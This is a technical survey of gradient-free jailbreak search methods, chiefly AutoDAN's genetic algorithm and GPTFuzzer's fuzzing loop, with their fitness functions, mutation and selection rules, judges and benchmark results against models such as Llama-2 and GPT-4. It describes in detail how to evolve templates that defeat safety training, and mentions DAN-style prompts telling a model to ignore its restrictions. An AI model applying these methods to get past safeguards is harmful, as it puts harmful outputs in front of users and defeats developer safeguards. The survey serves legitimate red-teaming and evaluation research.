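# Evolutionary and fuzzing search over jailbreak templates

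## Jailbreak templates and search without gradients

A jailbreak template is a reusable piece of text that leads a safety-trained language model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. An attacker inserts a forbidden request into a slot in the template and sends the whole text to the model. People wrote the early templates by hand, but since 2023 researchers have also searched for them automatically by adapting genetic algorithms, which imitate natural selection, and fuzzing, which software testers use to crash programs. Unlike GCG, the best-known automated attack, neither method needs the model's gradients.

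### What safety training does, and what a template adds

A language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. To write a response, the system picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers first train the network on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, including material that companies don't want their chatbots to repeat. They then train it again to respond the way people prefer. For ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2, they used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's responses and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. After this, a model usually refuses to help with harmful requests, such as help committing a crime.

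Aligned models usually refuse harmful requests. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) sent 388 harmful requests to commercial models without any attack. GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of them, GPT-4 with 8.0%, and Claude 2 and PaLM-2 with none. But alignment training does not delete what the model learned in pretraining. Zou and colleagues describe it as an after-the-fact repair of a model that can already generate harmful content, and a jailbreak exploits that remaining ability.

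Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *GPTFUZZER*, distinguish the question, the jailbreak template and the jailbreak prompt. The question, which this report calls the request, is the harmful thing the attacker wants answered. The template is the text around it, usually a description of a scenario followed by a placeholder. The prompt is what the model receives once the request has replaced the placeholder. Unlike a clever rewording of one request, a good template also works on requests its finder never tried.

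Developers can train a model to refuse known templates, but altered versions can still work. Yu and colleagues found that a hand-written template that worked on an early 2023 version of GPT-3.5 failed on a later version. When they added some text to the front, it worked on both. Hand-written templates are few and slow to write, so a test that uses only those will miss most variants. Yu and colleagues therefore argue for generating templates automatically.

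### Gradients, and three levels of access

GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), the method of Zou and colleagues, leaves the request unchanged and appends a short suffix, 20 tokens long in their experiments. The attacker chooses as a target the opening words of a response that agrees to the request. The loss is the negative log of the probability that the model assigns to those words, so a lower loss means agreement is more likely. At each step, the search computes the gradient of the loss, which estimates how the loss would change if each suffix token were replaced by any other token in the vocabulary. It lists the 256 most promising replacements for each position. Because the estimate is rough, it then draws 512 single-token swaps at random from those lists, runs the model on each to get the true loss, and keeps the best one. After up to 500 steps, the attacker has a suffix that often works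 and rarely reads like language. Computing the gradient means working backwards through every layer of the network, so the attacker needs the model's weights.

An attacker without the target's weights can optimize a suffix on open models and hope that it also works on the target. Zou and colleagues did this with Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open models, and tried four suffixes in turn on each request. At least one suffix worked on 86.6% of the requests against GPT-3.5, 46.9% against GPT-4 and 2.1% against Claude 2. In one run, transfer got worse in later steps as the suffix overfitted to the models that supplied the gradients.

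How much an attacker can see of the target therefore decides what kind of search is possible. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels:

- **Weights.** The attacker has the whole model and can compute any gradient. Gradient attacks such as GCG need this level.
- **Scores.** The attacker sends text and gets back token probabilities, but has no weights. There is no gradient to follow, yet the attacker can still measure how close a candidate came, because the probability of an agreeable opening can rise long before the model actually produces one. A genetic algorithm can rank its candidates by that number, as the system AutoDAN does.
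- **Text only.** The attacker sees the replies and nothing else, like any user of a chatbot. The search has to work from a judgment of each reply. Yu and colleagues built their fuzzer, GPTFuzzer, for this level.

Someone with the weights can run all three kinds of search but may still prefer to do without gradients. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, point out that evolutionary search needs only a score for each candidate, whereas usable gradients for discrete objects such as prompts can be hard or impossible to obtain. Another reason, drawn from experience with language models, is that small changes of wording can shift a model's behavior a lot and unpredictably. Nasr and colleagues therefore call current gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on the text. Two of them, Nasr and Carlini, also co-wrote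 the paper on GCG, itself a gradient attack.

### The genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates and scores each one with a fitness function. In the generic form that Dong and colleagues set out, the algorithm starts each round (a generation) by selecting parents, favoring those with high fitness. It then makes offspring through variation, which means mutation (changing one candidate) and crossover (combining two). Finally, it pools the offspring with the old population and selects which candidates survive into the next generation. It repeats this until it meets a stopping rule, such as a fixed number of generations or a high enough fitness.

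Suppose the population has four templates with fitness 8, 6, 3 and 1. The algorithm picks the 8 and the 6 as parents. Crossover joins the first half of one to the second half of the other, mutation rewords a few sentences, and the two offspring have fitness 9 and 4. The best four of the six candidates survive, with fitness 9, 8, 6 and 4. The procedure only requires that good parents produce good offspring more often than chance would and that the fitness measures something the attacker cares about, so it can work without any understanding of why the 9 beat the 8.

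### Fuzzing

*An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989) describes how fuzzing began. One of the three was working from home over a telephone line during a storm, and the rain put stray characters on the line that crashed programs that should have survived them. According to the project's page at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, Barton Miller set the idea as an assignment for his graduate operating-systems class in the fall of 1988, and the paper appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in December 1990. The three wrote a program called fuzz to generate random characters and fed its output to 88 standard utilities. On each of six UNIX systems, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities they tried crashed or hung. The original method still finds failures. *Classic Fuzz Testing* (University of Wisconsin-Madison, 2025) reports a failure rate of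 12% to 19% in a 2020 repeat that used no modern refinements.

The original fuzz program produced random characters and did not use the results of earlier runs to choose new ones. Later fuzzers keep a pool of seeds, which are well-formed inputs that the fuzzer modifies. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) gives a general model of fuzzers that includes a loop. The fuzzer chooses a seed from the pool, mutates it into a new input, runs the program on that input, and then keeps the input in the pool or discards it. A separate bug oracle decides whether a run broke the security rule under test. In the simplest case, it checks whether the program crashed.

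The influential rule for which inputs a fuzzer should keep came from AFL (american fuzzy lop), which Michał Zalewski released in 2013. AFL adds small markers to the program under test to track which branches each run takes. It keeps any input that causes a transition between parts of the code that no earlier input caused, even if the program doesn't crash. AFL++'s *Technical Details*, a document that AFL's successor project maintains, compares strategies on a UNIX tool called patch, starting from a dummy text file that reached 163 transitions. With a comparable number of runs, blind fuzzing reached 265 transitions and AFL's rule reached 2,597.

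### The same loop under two names

Zalewski, in *american fuzzy lop*, calls the core of his fuzzer an "instrumentation-guided genetic algorithm", and Manès and colleagues likewise treat the evolving seed pool as an evolutionary algorithm with code coverage as its fitness. Set side by side, and with templates in place of program inputs, the steps match almost one to one:

| Step | Genetic algorithm | Fuzzer | Search for jailbreak templates |
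|---|---|---|---|
| Start | initial population | initial seeds | existing templates, often hand-written |
| Choose | select parents by fitness | choose a seed | pick the template to build on |
| Change | mutation, crossover | mutation, sometimes splicing two inputs | reword one template or combine two |
| Test | compute fitness | execute the program | fill in a request and query the target model |
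| Keep | select survivors | add to the pool or discard | keep the templates that did well |
| Stop | generation limit or fitness goal | time limit | query budget spent |

A genetic algorithm usually keeps its population at a fixed size, so a strong new candidate replaces a weaker one. AFL's pool grows instead, because new finds do not automatically replace old ones. AFL++ explains that this lets a fuzzer explore several features of an input format that may be incompatible with each other. For templates, the equivalent worry is a population in which every member descends from one early success.

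The other, more important difference is the feedback. An outsider cannot count branches inside a commercial chatbot, so although AFL inspired Yu and colleagues, their search keeps a new template only if the response counts as a successful jailbreak. This is like a fuzzer that saves only the inputs that already crash the program. Manès and colleagues mention fuzzers that add crashing inputs to the pool, but in software fuzzing this is a secondary practice. Yes-or-no feedback does not distinguish a near miss from a complete failure, while access to scores does. An attacker with text-only access can recover some of that distinction by trying each template on many requests and counting the successes, but this takes many more queries.

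### Counting successes

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests for which the target gives a response that counts as a jailbreak. This definition doesn't fix the number of attempts per request, and two ASRs are comparable only if the attackers had the same number. In the GPT-4 experiment above, no single suffix succeeded on more than 34.5% of the requests, but trying four suffixes on each request raised the rate to 46.9%. With PaLM-2, Zou and colleagues checked eight responses per request and counted a success if any of them complied.

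They also need the same judge, the rule or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. The simplest judge is a list of refusal phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) uses one with some thirty entries, including "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and counts an attack as successful if none of them appears in the response. This method is fast and easy to reproduce, but it counts gibberish as a jailbreak, and it counts a response that fully complies but mentions that the act is illegal as a refusal, because "illegal" is on the list. Human readers are more accurate but cost more. Zou and colleagues asked whether the model had made a reasonable attempt at the request, and acknowledged that deciding this may require human judgment. A trained judge, a language model that classifies responses, falls between the two, and GPTFuzzer uses one.

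The choice of judge also affects what the search finds. Candidates that the judge wrongly accepts stay in the pool and produce offspring, so the search tends to find the judge's false positives. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand.

### Perplexity

Templates and GCG suffixes differ in how natural they look, and perplexity puts a number on that. A language model assigns a probability to a whole text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Perplexity takes this product and corrects for length. For a text of $N$ tokens,

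$$\text{PPL} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)^{-1/N} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

If a model assigns four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.83. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens at each step. If every token had probability 0.001, the perplexity would be 1,000. Garbled text has higher perplexity than ordinary prose, so a filter that blocks inputs above some threshold may catch a GCG suffix but is much less likely to catch a fluent template. Perplexity depends on the model used to measure it.

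### Static and adaptive tests

Evaluators can test such a filter, like any defense, in two ways. In a static test, they run a fixed set of existing attacks that were designed without this defense in mind. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows how the defense works and optimizes against it. Security researchers insist on the adaptive test because a real attacker moves after the defender and can study the defense. Nasr and colleagues trace the assumption that the attacker knows the design to Kerckhoffs's 1883 work on cryptography. They also point to image classifiers, where leading conferences published defenses that variants of simple, known attacks then regularly broke. By their standard, running unmodified GCG against a defended model is not enough, because it has not been adapted to the defense.

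The loops above are well suited to adaptive testing. The attacker runs the search against the defended system, so templates that the defense blocks get low fitness and drop out, and the search moves toward templates that get through. Finding a working template shows that the defense has failed, but finding none is less informative, because a different search or a larger query budget might succeed.

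## AutoDAN: a genetic algorithm scored by token probabilities

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, used a genetic algorithm to evolve whole, readable templates against open models. The name refers to DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a series of templates that ChatGPT users began writing by hand and sharing online in 2022. A DAN template asks the model to play a character that ignores its restrictions. Liu and colleagues wanted to generate such templates automatically, as GCG does with suffixes, while keeping them fluent enough to pass a perplexity filter. *AutoDAN: Interpretable Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) describes a different attack with the same name, which uses gradients.

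Liu and colleagues did not use gradients because they wanted to reword sentences. Rewording changes many tokens at once, in ways that must fit together, and the gradient estimates that guide GCG are for single-token changes, so they offer little help in choosing a rewording.

### The starting population

A standard genetic algorithm starts with random candidates, but random text almost never works as a jailbreak template. Liu and colleagues instead start with one handwritten DAN template, which they call the prototype, and have GPT-4 reword it repeatedly. The reworded versions stay close to a text that already worked on some models, but their vocabulary and sentence structure vary enough for the search to select among them.

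Whoever runs the search chooses the population size. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) ran AutoDAN with 256 templates, while *CRaFT* (2026), a study of the internal features behind refusals, used 16. The original experiments ran the algorithm separately for every request, so each request got its own template.

### Fitness

The fitness function is GCG's loss with the sign reversed: the log-probability that the target begins its response with an affirmative opening, which agrees to the request and restates it. For a template $J$ filled with a request $q$, and an opening made of the tokens $r_1,\dots,r_k$, the fitness is

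$$S(J) = \log P(r_1,\dots,r_k \mid J,q) = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P(r_j \mid J,q,r_1,\dots,r_{j-1}).$$

Suppose the opening has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.75. The product is 0.3, and the fitness is the natural logarithm of 0.3, about −1.2. Fitness can't rise above zero, and values closer to zero are better.

If a template raises the opening's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, the model will still refuse almost every time. But the fitness rises from about −13.8 to −6.9, and the search can build on that template.

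### Elitism and softmax selection

Once every template has a score, the algorithm copies the best ones unchanged into the next generation. This step, called elitism, guarantees that the best fitness in the population never gets worse. Liu and colleagues set the elite rate at 0.1, so the algorithm copies the top tenth.

The rest of the next generation comes from parents that the algorithm draws at random, favoring high fitness. A template's chance in each draw is its softmax probability:

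$$P(J_i) = \frac{e^{S(J_i)}}{\sum_{j} e^{S(J_j)}},$$

where the sum runs over all templates in the draw. Take four templates with invented scores:

| Template | Fitness $S$ | $e^{S}$ | Selection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.2 | 0.301 | 0.42 |
| B | −1.5 | 0.223 | 0.31 |
| C | −2.0 | 0.135 | 0.19 |
| D | −3.0 | 0.050 | 0.07 |

The third column adds up to 0.709, and dividing each entry by that total gives the last column. If the algorithm draws four parents and can pick the same template more than once, A appears 1.7 times on average, and D has about a 75% chance of not appearing.

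Because fitness is a log-probability, $e^{S}$ is the probability that the target assigns to the affirmative opening. A template's chance of becoming a parent is therefore proportional to that probability. A is six times as likely as D to become a parent because the target is six times as likely to produce that opening after A.

Selection probabilities depend only on differences in fitness. If all four scores were ten lower, the probabilities would be the same, so the method can still rank templates when all of them are far from working. However, large gaps make selection very lopsided. A template that scores 5 higher than another is about 148 times as likely to be drawn, and its descendants can fill the population within a few generations.

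### Crossover and rewriting

The algorithm takes the parents in pairs, crossing each pair with probability 0.5 and otherwise passing both on unchanged. To cross two templates, it splits each into sentences and picks up to five break points at random. For each stretch between break points, it flips a coin to decide which child gets which parent's sentences. With six sentences in each parent and breaks after the second and fourth, one child might get sentences 1, 2, 5 and 6 from A and 3 and 4 from B, and the other child would get the rest.

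Cutting the templates this way works better than cutting two unrelated essays, which would produce nonsense. The templates all descend from the same prototype, so sentences in the same position usually serve the same purpose.

The mutator model then rewrites each child with a 1% probability. In their runs, Nguyen and colleagues kept the 12 best of 256 templates unchanged and filled the other 244 places with children, so the model rewrote about two or three children per round. Almost all the variation therefore comes from recombining sentences already in the population. Liu and colleagues call this version AutoDAN-GA.

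### Word scores, and why the plain version stalls

AutoDAN-GA often gets stuck. Liu and colleagues found that its loss soon flattened out, which they took as a sign that the search had reached a local minimum, where none of the available changes lowers the loss.

This can happen because crossover only recombines existing sentences. Two parents with ten sentences each can yield at most $2^{10}$, or 1,024, different texts, all made from the same twenty sentences. As selection favors templates related to the highest-scoring one, parents also share more and more sentences. Crossing two identical templates changes nothing, and rewrites are too rare to bring in much new wording.

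The second version, AutoDAN-HGA, adds a search over words. (HGA stands for hierarchical genetic algorithm, since it works on two levels of the text.) The algorithm gives each word the average fitness of all the templates that contain it, leaving out common words and proper nouns. It then averages this with the word's score from the previous round:

$$m_t(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(m_{t-1}(w) + \bar{S}_t(w)\right),$$

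where $\bar{S}_t(w)$ is the word's average fitness in round $t$. If a word appears in templates with fitness −1.2 and −2.0, its average is −1.6. If its previous score was −2.0, its new score is −1.8. Liu and colleagues call this momentum, a term from optimization for carrying part of the last step into the next, and they use it because fitness can jump around between rounds.

The algorithm keeps the highest-scoring words and uses them to replace near-synonyms in the other templates, making each replacement with some probability. After five rounds of this, it does one round of selection and crossover on whole sentences, then repeats the cycle.

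The word scores are crude because a useless word in the best template gets credit for everything around it, and averaging over several templates only partly corrects for that. But the word search can help even if it is often wrong, because it makes changes that crossover can't. Changing one verb may improve a template that no exchange of sentences would, and crossover can then reuse the altered sentence. In the loss plot, AutoDAN-HGA kept improving after AutoDAN-GA had stalled.

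### When the search stops, and what access it needs

The search ends after 100 iterations, or earlier if the start of the target's response contains none of the phrases on a refusal list. The list has 28 entries, most taken from the one used for GCG. Stopping early saves time on easy requests, but the search then ends at the first response that avoids the phrases, even if that response is poor.

AutoDAN computes no gradients, but its fitness function needs token probabilities, even for a response opening that the model would almost never write. The attack therefore requires score access, not just the model's text output.

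Other researchers disagree on how to classify AutoDAN. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) lists it as white-box, meaning the attacker has full access to the model, although the paper also defines a gray-box category for attacks that use token probabilities without weights or gradients. *CRaFT* calls AutoDAN gray-box. Part of the confusion is that Liu and colleagues describe their experiments as white-box, since they ran the search on open models whose weights they had.

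### Results on three open models

Liu and colleagues tested AutoDAN on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests that Zou and colleagues had published with GCG. The target models were Vicuna-7B, Guanaco-7B and Llama-2-7B-chat, with Llama-2 run without a system prompt (a standing instruction that an operator puts before the conversation). They judged responses with the refusal list and with a second check they call Recheck, in which GPT-4 decided whether the response essentially answered the request. Each cell gives the ASR under the refusal list, then under Recheck, in percent.

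| Attack | Vicuna-7B | Guanaco-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten DAN template | 34.2 / 33.9 | 36.2 / 35.4 | 2.3 / 3.5 |
| GCG | 97.1 / 87.5 | 98.1 / 97.5 | 45.4 / 43.1 |
| AutoDAN-GA | 97.3 / 95.0 | 98.3 / 94.6 | 56.2 / 58.5 |
| AutoDAN-HGA | 97.7 / 91.7 | 98.5 / 93.7 | 60.8 / 65.6 |

All three automated methods succeed on nearly every request against Vicuna and Guanaco when judged by the refusal list, so results on those models don't show which attack is stronger. Llama-2 is a more useful comparison because Meta trained it extensively to refuse. On Llama-2, the handwritten template worked on 2% of requests, GCG on 45%, and AutoDAN-HGA on 61%.

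To find out where the gain came from, Liu and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time. They optimized the templates on Llama-2 and then also sent them to the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. These are the ASRs under the refusal list, in percent:

| Version | Llama-2-7B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten DAN template, no search | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Genetic algorithm, ordinary starting text | 27.3 | 30.2 |
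| + DAN template as the starting text | 41.5 | 45.4 |
| + mutator model | 56.2 | 61.9 |
| + word level | 60.8 | 65.8 |

The ordinary starting text was about as long as the DAN template and told the model to be an assistant that responds to every query. From this text, the search still reached 27% on Llama-2. Starting from the DAN template added 14 points, and using a mutator model instead of simple synonym replacement added another 15. The word level, the most original part of the algorithm, added 5. Each part was added on top of the previous ones, so the individual gains might have been different in another order.

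A smaller experiment with 100 requests supports the same conclusion about the mutator. When Liu and colleagues built the starting population by replacing about a tenth of the words with dictionary synonyms, AutoDAN-GA succeeded on 33% of the requests, compared with 51% when a language model did the rewording. The quality of the proposed changes seems to matter at least as much as how sophisticated the selection method is.

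### Reuse and transfer

Liu and colleagues tested whether a template optimized for one request works on others by trying each template on the next 20 requests in the list. AutoDAN-HGA's templates still worked about 80% of the time on Vicuna and Guanaco. On Llama-2 they worked 28% of the time, compared with 61% when the method optimized a template for each request. That was still twelve times the rate of the handwritten template, and GCG's suffixes worked 13% of the time.

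The templates also transferred well between the open models. Templates found by searching on one model worked on 71% to 74% of requests when sent to a different model, either Vicuna or Guanaco, while GCG's suffixes worked on 12% to 14%. Liu and colleagues speculate that gradients fit a suffix to the peculiarities of one model, whereas wording that makes sense exploits weaknesses that many models share.

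Part of the transfer may come from the starting point. The unmodified DAN template already worked on about a third of the requests to Vicuna and Guanaco, so the templates evolved from it started with an advantage that GCG's suffixes lacked. That can't be the whole explanation, because on GPT-3.5 the DAN template worked on 0.4% of requests and the templates evolved from it worked on 66%.

Transfer to better-defended models was much weaker. Templates found on Vicuna or Guanaco worked on only 6% of requests to Llama-2. Under the refusal list, templates from Llama-2 succeeded against the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on five of 520 requests (0.96%) for AutoDAN-GA and four (0.77%) for AutoDAN-HGA. Liu and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was highly robust to these attacks, and said that their main purpose was to test open models.

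### The judges

AutoDAN uses the refusal list both to stop the search and to count successes. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) warn that using one judge for both purposes can lead to overfitting. Their benchmark, *HarmBench*, which covers 18 attacks on 33 models and defenses, includes a separate judge for use during the search.

Liu and colleagues checked their judges against people. Five participants read Llama-2's responses to GCG attacks on the first 50 AdvBench requests and decided by majority whether each one answered the request. The participants and the refusal list each counted 14% of the responses as successes, but they agreed on only 76% of individual responses.

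The participants and the refusal list each counted seven of the 50 responses as successes, but they disagreed on twelve responses, so they had only one success in common. The list missed six real successes and accepted six false ones, and these errors canceled out in the total. GPT-4 agreed with the participants on 90% of the responses. It counted twelve successes, so it must have included all seven that the participants found and five that they rejected. The sample is small and comes from GCG, whose garbled suffixes may produce stranger responses than AutoDAN's prose, but it gives little reason to trust the first number in each cell of the results table.

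Mazeika and colleagues got a similar result using a larger set of hand-labeled responses from many attacks. The refusal-phrase method agreed with the human labels 70% of the time, and a GPT-4 judge agreed with them 88% of the time.

Nguyen and colleagues showed more clearly how much this matters for AutoDAN when they reran it on 50 AdvBench requests, with one final response for each. They used three judges: a refusal list, a classifier trained on human preferences, and Qwen3-30B, which followed written criteria from StrongREJECT, an earlier benchmark. Those criteria give a refusal zero and score other responses by how specific and convincing they are.

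| Judge | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal list | 4% | 100% | 86% |
| Trained classifier | 0% | 4% | 16% |
| Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT criteria | 0% | 64% | 46% |

On Vicuna, the same attack scores 4% or 100% depending on the judge. The 64% should be compared with a baseline of 24%, the share of Vicuna's responses that the same judge counted as successes when Nguyen and colleagues sent the requests without any attack. They ran the experiment once, did not validate the Qwen3-30B judge against human labels, and did not set out to reproduce the original scores, so their figures are better evidence about the judges than about AutoDAN's exact strength.

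### What the affirmative opening leaves out

A related weakness is that the fitness function measures how likely the model is to start agreeing, but a model can agree in its first sentence and then say nothing harmful. GCG and AutoDAN share this objective, so evidence about one is relevant to the other.

Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, ran 800 GCG attacks on Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 and labeled every response by hand, counting only complete, on-topic and realistic answers as successes. About 90% of the attacks failed. When the loss was lower, the models refused outright less often, but more of their responses were incomplete or evasive, such as turning the request into a joke. The failure rate stayed above 80% even at low loss.

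They then removed the search, wrote the affirmative opening into the model's response themselves, and let the model continue. This is the best possible result under the objective, since the loss is zero. The outright refusals disappeared, but most of the other failures remained.

The objective can also make a model look safer than it is, because it uses the same target opening for every model, even one that rarely begins its answers that way. Llama-3 usually begins an answer with "Here" and rarely with "Sure", the first word of the standard opening. When Zhu and colleagues dropped "Sure", GCG reached a lower loss and succeeded more often. When they chose openings to suit each model, GCG's ASR on Llama-3 rose from 16% to 70%.

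*ECHO* (2026) compares four ways of scoring candidates within a single search: at random, by whether the response repeats words from the request, by the log-probability of an affirmative opening, and by how harmful the whole response is. Scoring by log-probability produced affirmative openings but did not lead the search to harmful answers. Scoring the whole response worked better.

AutoDAN's results suggest the same problem. The word level lowered the loss, but with GPT-4 as the judge, AutoDAN-HGA succeeded less often than AutoDAN-GA on Vicuna (91.7% versus 95.0%) and Guanaco (93.7% versus 94.6%). The differences are small, and the word level did help on Llama-2, but a lower loss doesn't guarantee more successes.

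### Llama-2 with a strong system prompt

Liu and colleagues got the 61% on Llama-2 after removing its system prompt. They acknowledge that the genetic algorithm performs poorly when the model has a robust system prompt, and they compare the problem to vanishing gradients, in which the signal that guides a neural network's training becomes too small to use.

The selection formula shows how this could happen. If a system prompt makes the affirmative opening extremely unlikely whatever the template, the scores may be almost equal, say −20.0, −20.1, −20.1 and −20.2. The selection probabilities are then between 0.23 and 0.28, so the algorithm chooses parents nearly at random. GCG can use the gradient to find promising changes even when all its current candidates are bad, whereas AutoDAN depends on a rewording that happens to score clearly higher than the rest.

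Liu and colleagues add that AutoDAN still does well on most models, and cite HarmBench as support. That is a fair reading of the averages, 53% for AutoDAN and 54% for GCG, but the results vary widely between models. Mazeika and colleagues measured 66% for AutoDAN on Vicuna-7B. On Llama-2-7B they measured 0.5%, slightly less than the 0.8% they got with no attack, while GCG reached 32.5%.

Several differences could explain the gap between 0.5% and 61%. Mazeika and colleagues used other requests and a stricter judge, and to save money they replaced the closed models inside the attacks with an open one, which may have produced weaker rewordings. *CRaFT* used the default settings of Mazeika and colleagues' implementation and lists a population of only 16. Nguyen and colleagues reran AutoDAN with a population of 256 and, like the original, used AdvBench requests and a refusal list, but reached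 only 4% on Llama-2. Outside the original setup, AutoDAN has done well against lightly defended models but has had almost no success against Llama-2.

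## GPTFuzzer: fuzzing with text-only access

GPTFuzzer, which Yu and colleagues published in September 2023, is designed to search without the token probabilities that guide AutoDAN. Such a search depends heavily on its starting templates and on the judge that evaluates the replies.

### The loop

The seed pool starts with 77 templates that people had written and shared online. Yu and colleagues took them from an earlier collection and left out templates that had to be reworked by hand for each new request. They condensed templates that needed several turns of conversation into one message, so that each test takes one query.

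The search then follows the usual fuzzing loop. A mutator model changes a template, and the new version joins the pool only if the judge classifies the target's reply as a jailbreak.

The fuzzer can also search for one template that works on many requests. In that case, it tries each new template on every request and sets the template's reward to the share of requests on which it succeeds. A template enters the pool if it succeeds on even one request. Its reward matters only later, when the fuzzer chooses which template to build on.

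### Five kinds of mutation

The fuzzer chooses at random among five kinds of mutation. *Generate* writes a new template in the style of the old one, *crossover* merges two templates, *expand* adds text at the beginning, *shorten* condenses the template, and *rephrase* rewords it while keeping the meaning. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) writes the mutations and samples its words at random, so the same seed can produce many different templates.

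GPTFuzzer's seeds were written by many people and describe unrelated scenarios, so swapping sentences between them, as AutoDAN does with its own prompts, would rarely produce a coherent text. A language model can instead write a new text that combines two scenarios. GPTFuzzer uses its mutator model to write every new candidate, whereas AutoDAN uses a language model on about 1% of its candidates.

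Yu and colleagues compared mutator models by scoring samples of their output by hand from 0 to 3. GPT-4 scored slightly higher than ChatGPT on most operations, but it took 15 minutes to complete the test while ChatGPT took 6, so they used ChatGPT.

### A judge trained on 7,700 replies

A fuzzer needs a judge that is fast and cheap enough to read tens of thousands of replies, so Yu and colleagues trained their own. They sent ChatGPT each of 100 requests in all 77 templates and labeled the 7,700 replies by hand. *LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a peer-reviewed version of the same work with new experiments, reports that the labeling took four researchers about three days.

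GPTFuzzer sorts replies into four types. In a full refusal, the model declines the request. In a partial refusal, it plays the role that the template assigns but withholds the forbidden content. In partial compliance, it gives the content with a warning, and in full compliance it gives the content without one. Both kinds of compliance count as jailbreaks.

They then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model often used for classification, on 80% of the replies and tested it on the other 20%, which answered requests absent from the training set. The table compares it with four alternatives on these 1,540 test replies. The true-positive rate is the share of real jailbreaks that a judge catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of other replies that it wrongly labels as jailbreaks.

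| Judge | Accuracy | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal list | 71.0% | 34.3% | 8.8% | under 1 second |
| OpenAI moderation service | 67.6% | 12.7% | 3.3% | 4 minutes |
| ChatGPT | 87.8% | 87.8% | 12.3% | 9 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 92.0% | 92.5% | 8.2% | 87 minutes |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 96.2% | 94.1% | 2.7% | 37 seconds |

The moderation service missed most jailbreaks, perhaps because a reply can give useful instructions for a crime without using offensive words. RoBERTa was the most accurate judge and faster than every other method except the refusal list.

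But the test was easier than the judge's real task. All the test replies came from ChatGPT and from the same 77 templates that produced the training replies. During a search, the judge classifies other models' replies to templates created after its training. *Characterizing and Evaluating the Reliability of LLMs against Jailbreak Attacks* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested the judge on 100 replies from its own experiments, which covered ten kinds of attack and 13 models. Three graduate students labeled the replies by majority vote. The judge's labels matched theirs 80% of the time. It wrongly accepted 22% of the replies that weren't jailbreaks and missed 17% of those that were. The sample is small, but 22% is about eight times the error rate in the original test.

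### Choosing the next seed

The fuzzer could pick its next seed at random or cycle through the pool in order (round-robin selection), but both methods spend as much effort on weak templates as on strong ones. Always picking the best template so far can neglect good templates that may just have been unlucky in their first few tries.

The upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule comes from research on how a gambler should divide coins among slot machines with unknown payouts. It gives each seed a score and picks the highest:

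$$\text{score} = \bar{r} + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n+1}}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the seed's average reward, $N$ is the number of rounds so far, $n$ is the number of times the fuzzer has chosen this seed, and $c$ is a constant. The first term favors seeds that have done well. The second favors seeds that the fuzzer has rarely tried, because it shrinks each time the fuzzer picks the seed.

Suppose that after 100 rounds the pool has three seeds, and $c$ is 0.5:

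| Seed | Times chosen | Average reward | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 79 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| B | 15 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| C | 6 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

The fuzzer picks B. A has the best record, but after 79 tries there's little doubt about how good it is, whereas B might be better than its average suggests. With $c$ at 0.1, the bonuses would be a fifth as large and the fuzzer would pick A.

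Yu and colleagues found that UCB tends to concentrate on the descendants of a seed that succeeded early. One reason may be that the fuzzer adds each successful offspring to the pool as a separate seed with $n=0$, which gives it a large initial bonus in the formula. Families with more successful members therefore collect more bonuses.

### MCTS-Explore

To spread the search more widely, Yu and colleagues adapted Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a method best known for helping game-playing programs decide which sequences of moves to examine. In GPTFuzzer's tree, the 77 original templates branch from the root, and each successful mutation branches from the template it came from.

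To choose a seed, the fuzzer starts at the root, moves to the branch with the highest UCB-style score, and repeats this until it reaches a template with no offspring. It then tests a mutation of that template and updates the average reward of every template along the path. When the fuzzer compares families, each now counts as a single branch, however many templates it contains.

Standard MCTS still has two problems here. Once a template has offspring, the fuzzer can never select it again, even if it is better than all of them. The search can also keep extending one successful family. The new version, MCTS-Explore, has three added parameters to deal with this:

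- **$p$, the chance of stopping early.** After each step down the tree, the fuzzer stops with probability $p$ and uses the template it has reached, so older templates remain available.
- **$\alpha$, the penalty for depth.** The fuzzer subtracts $\alpha$ times the length of the path from the reward, so long lines of descent earn less and the search is more likely to turn to other families.
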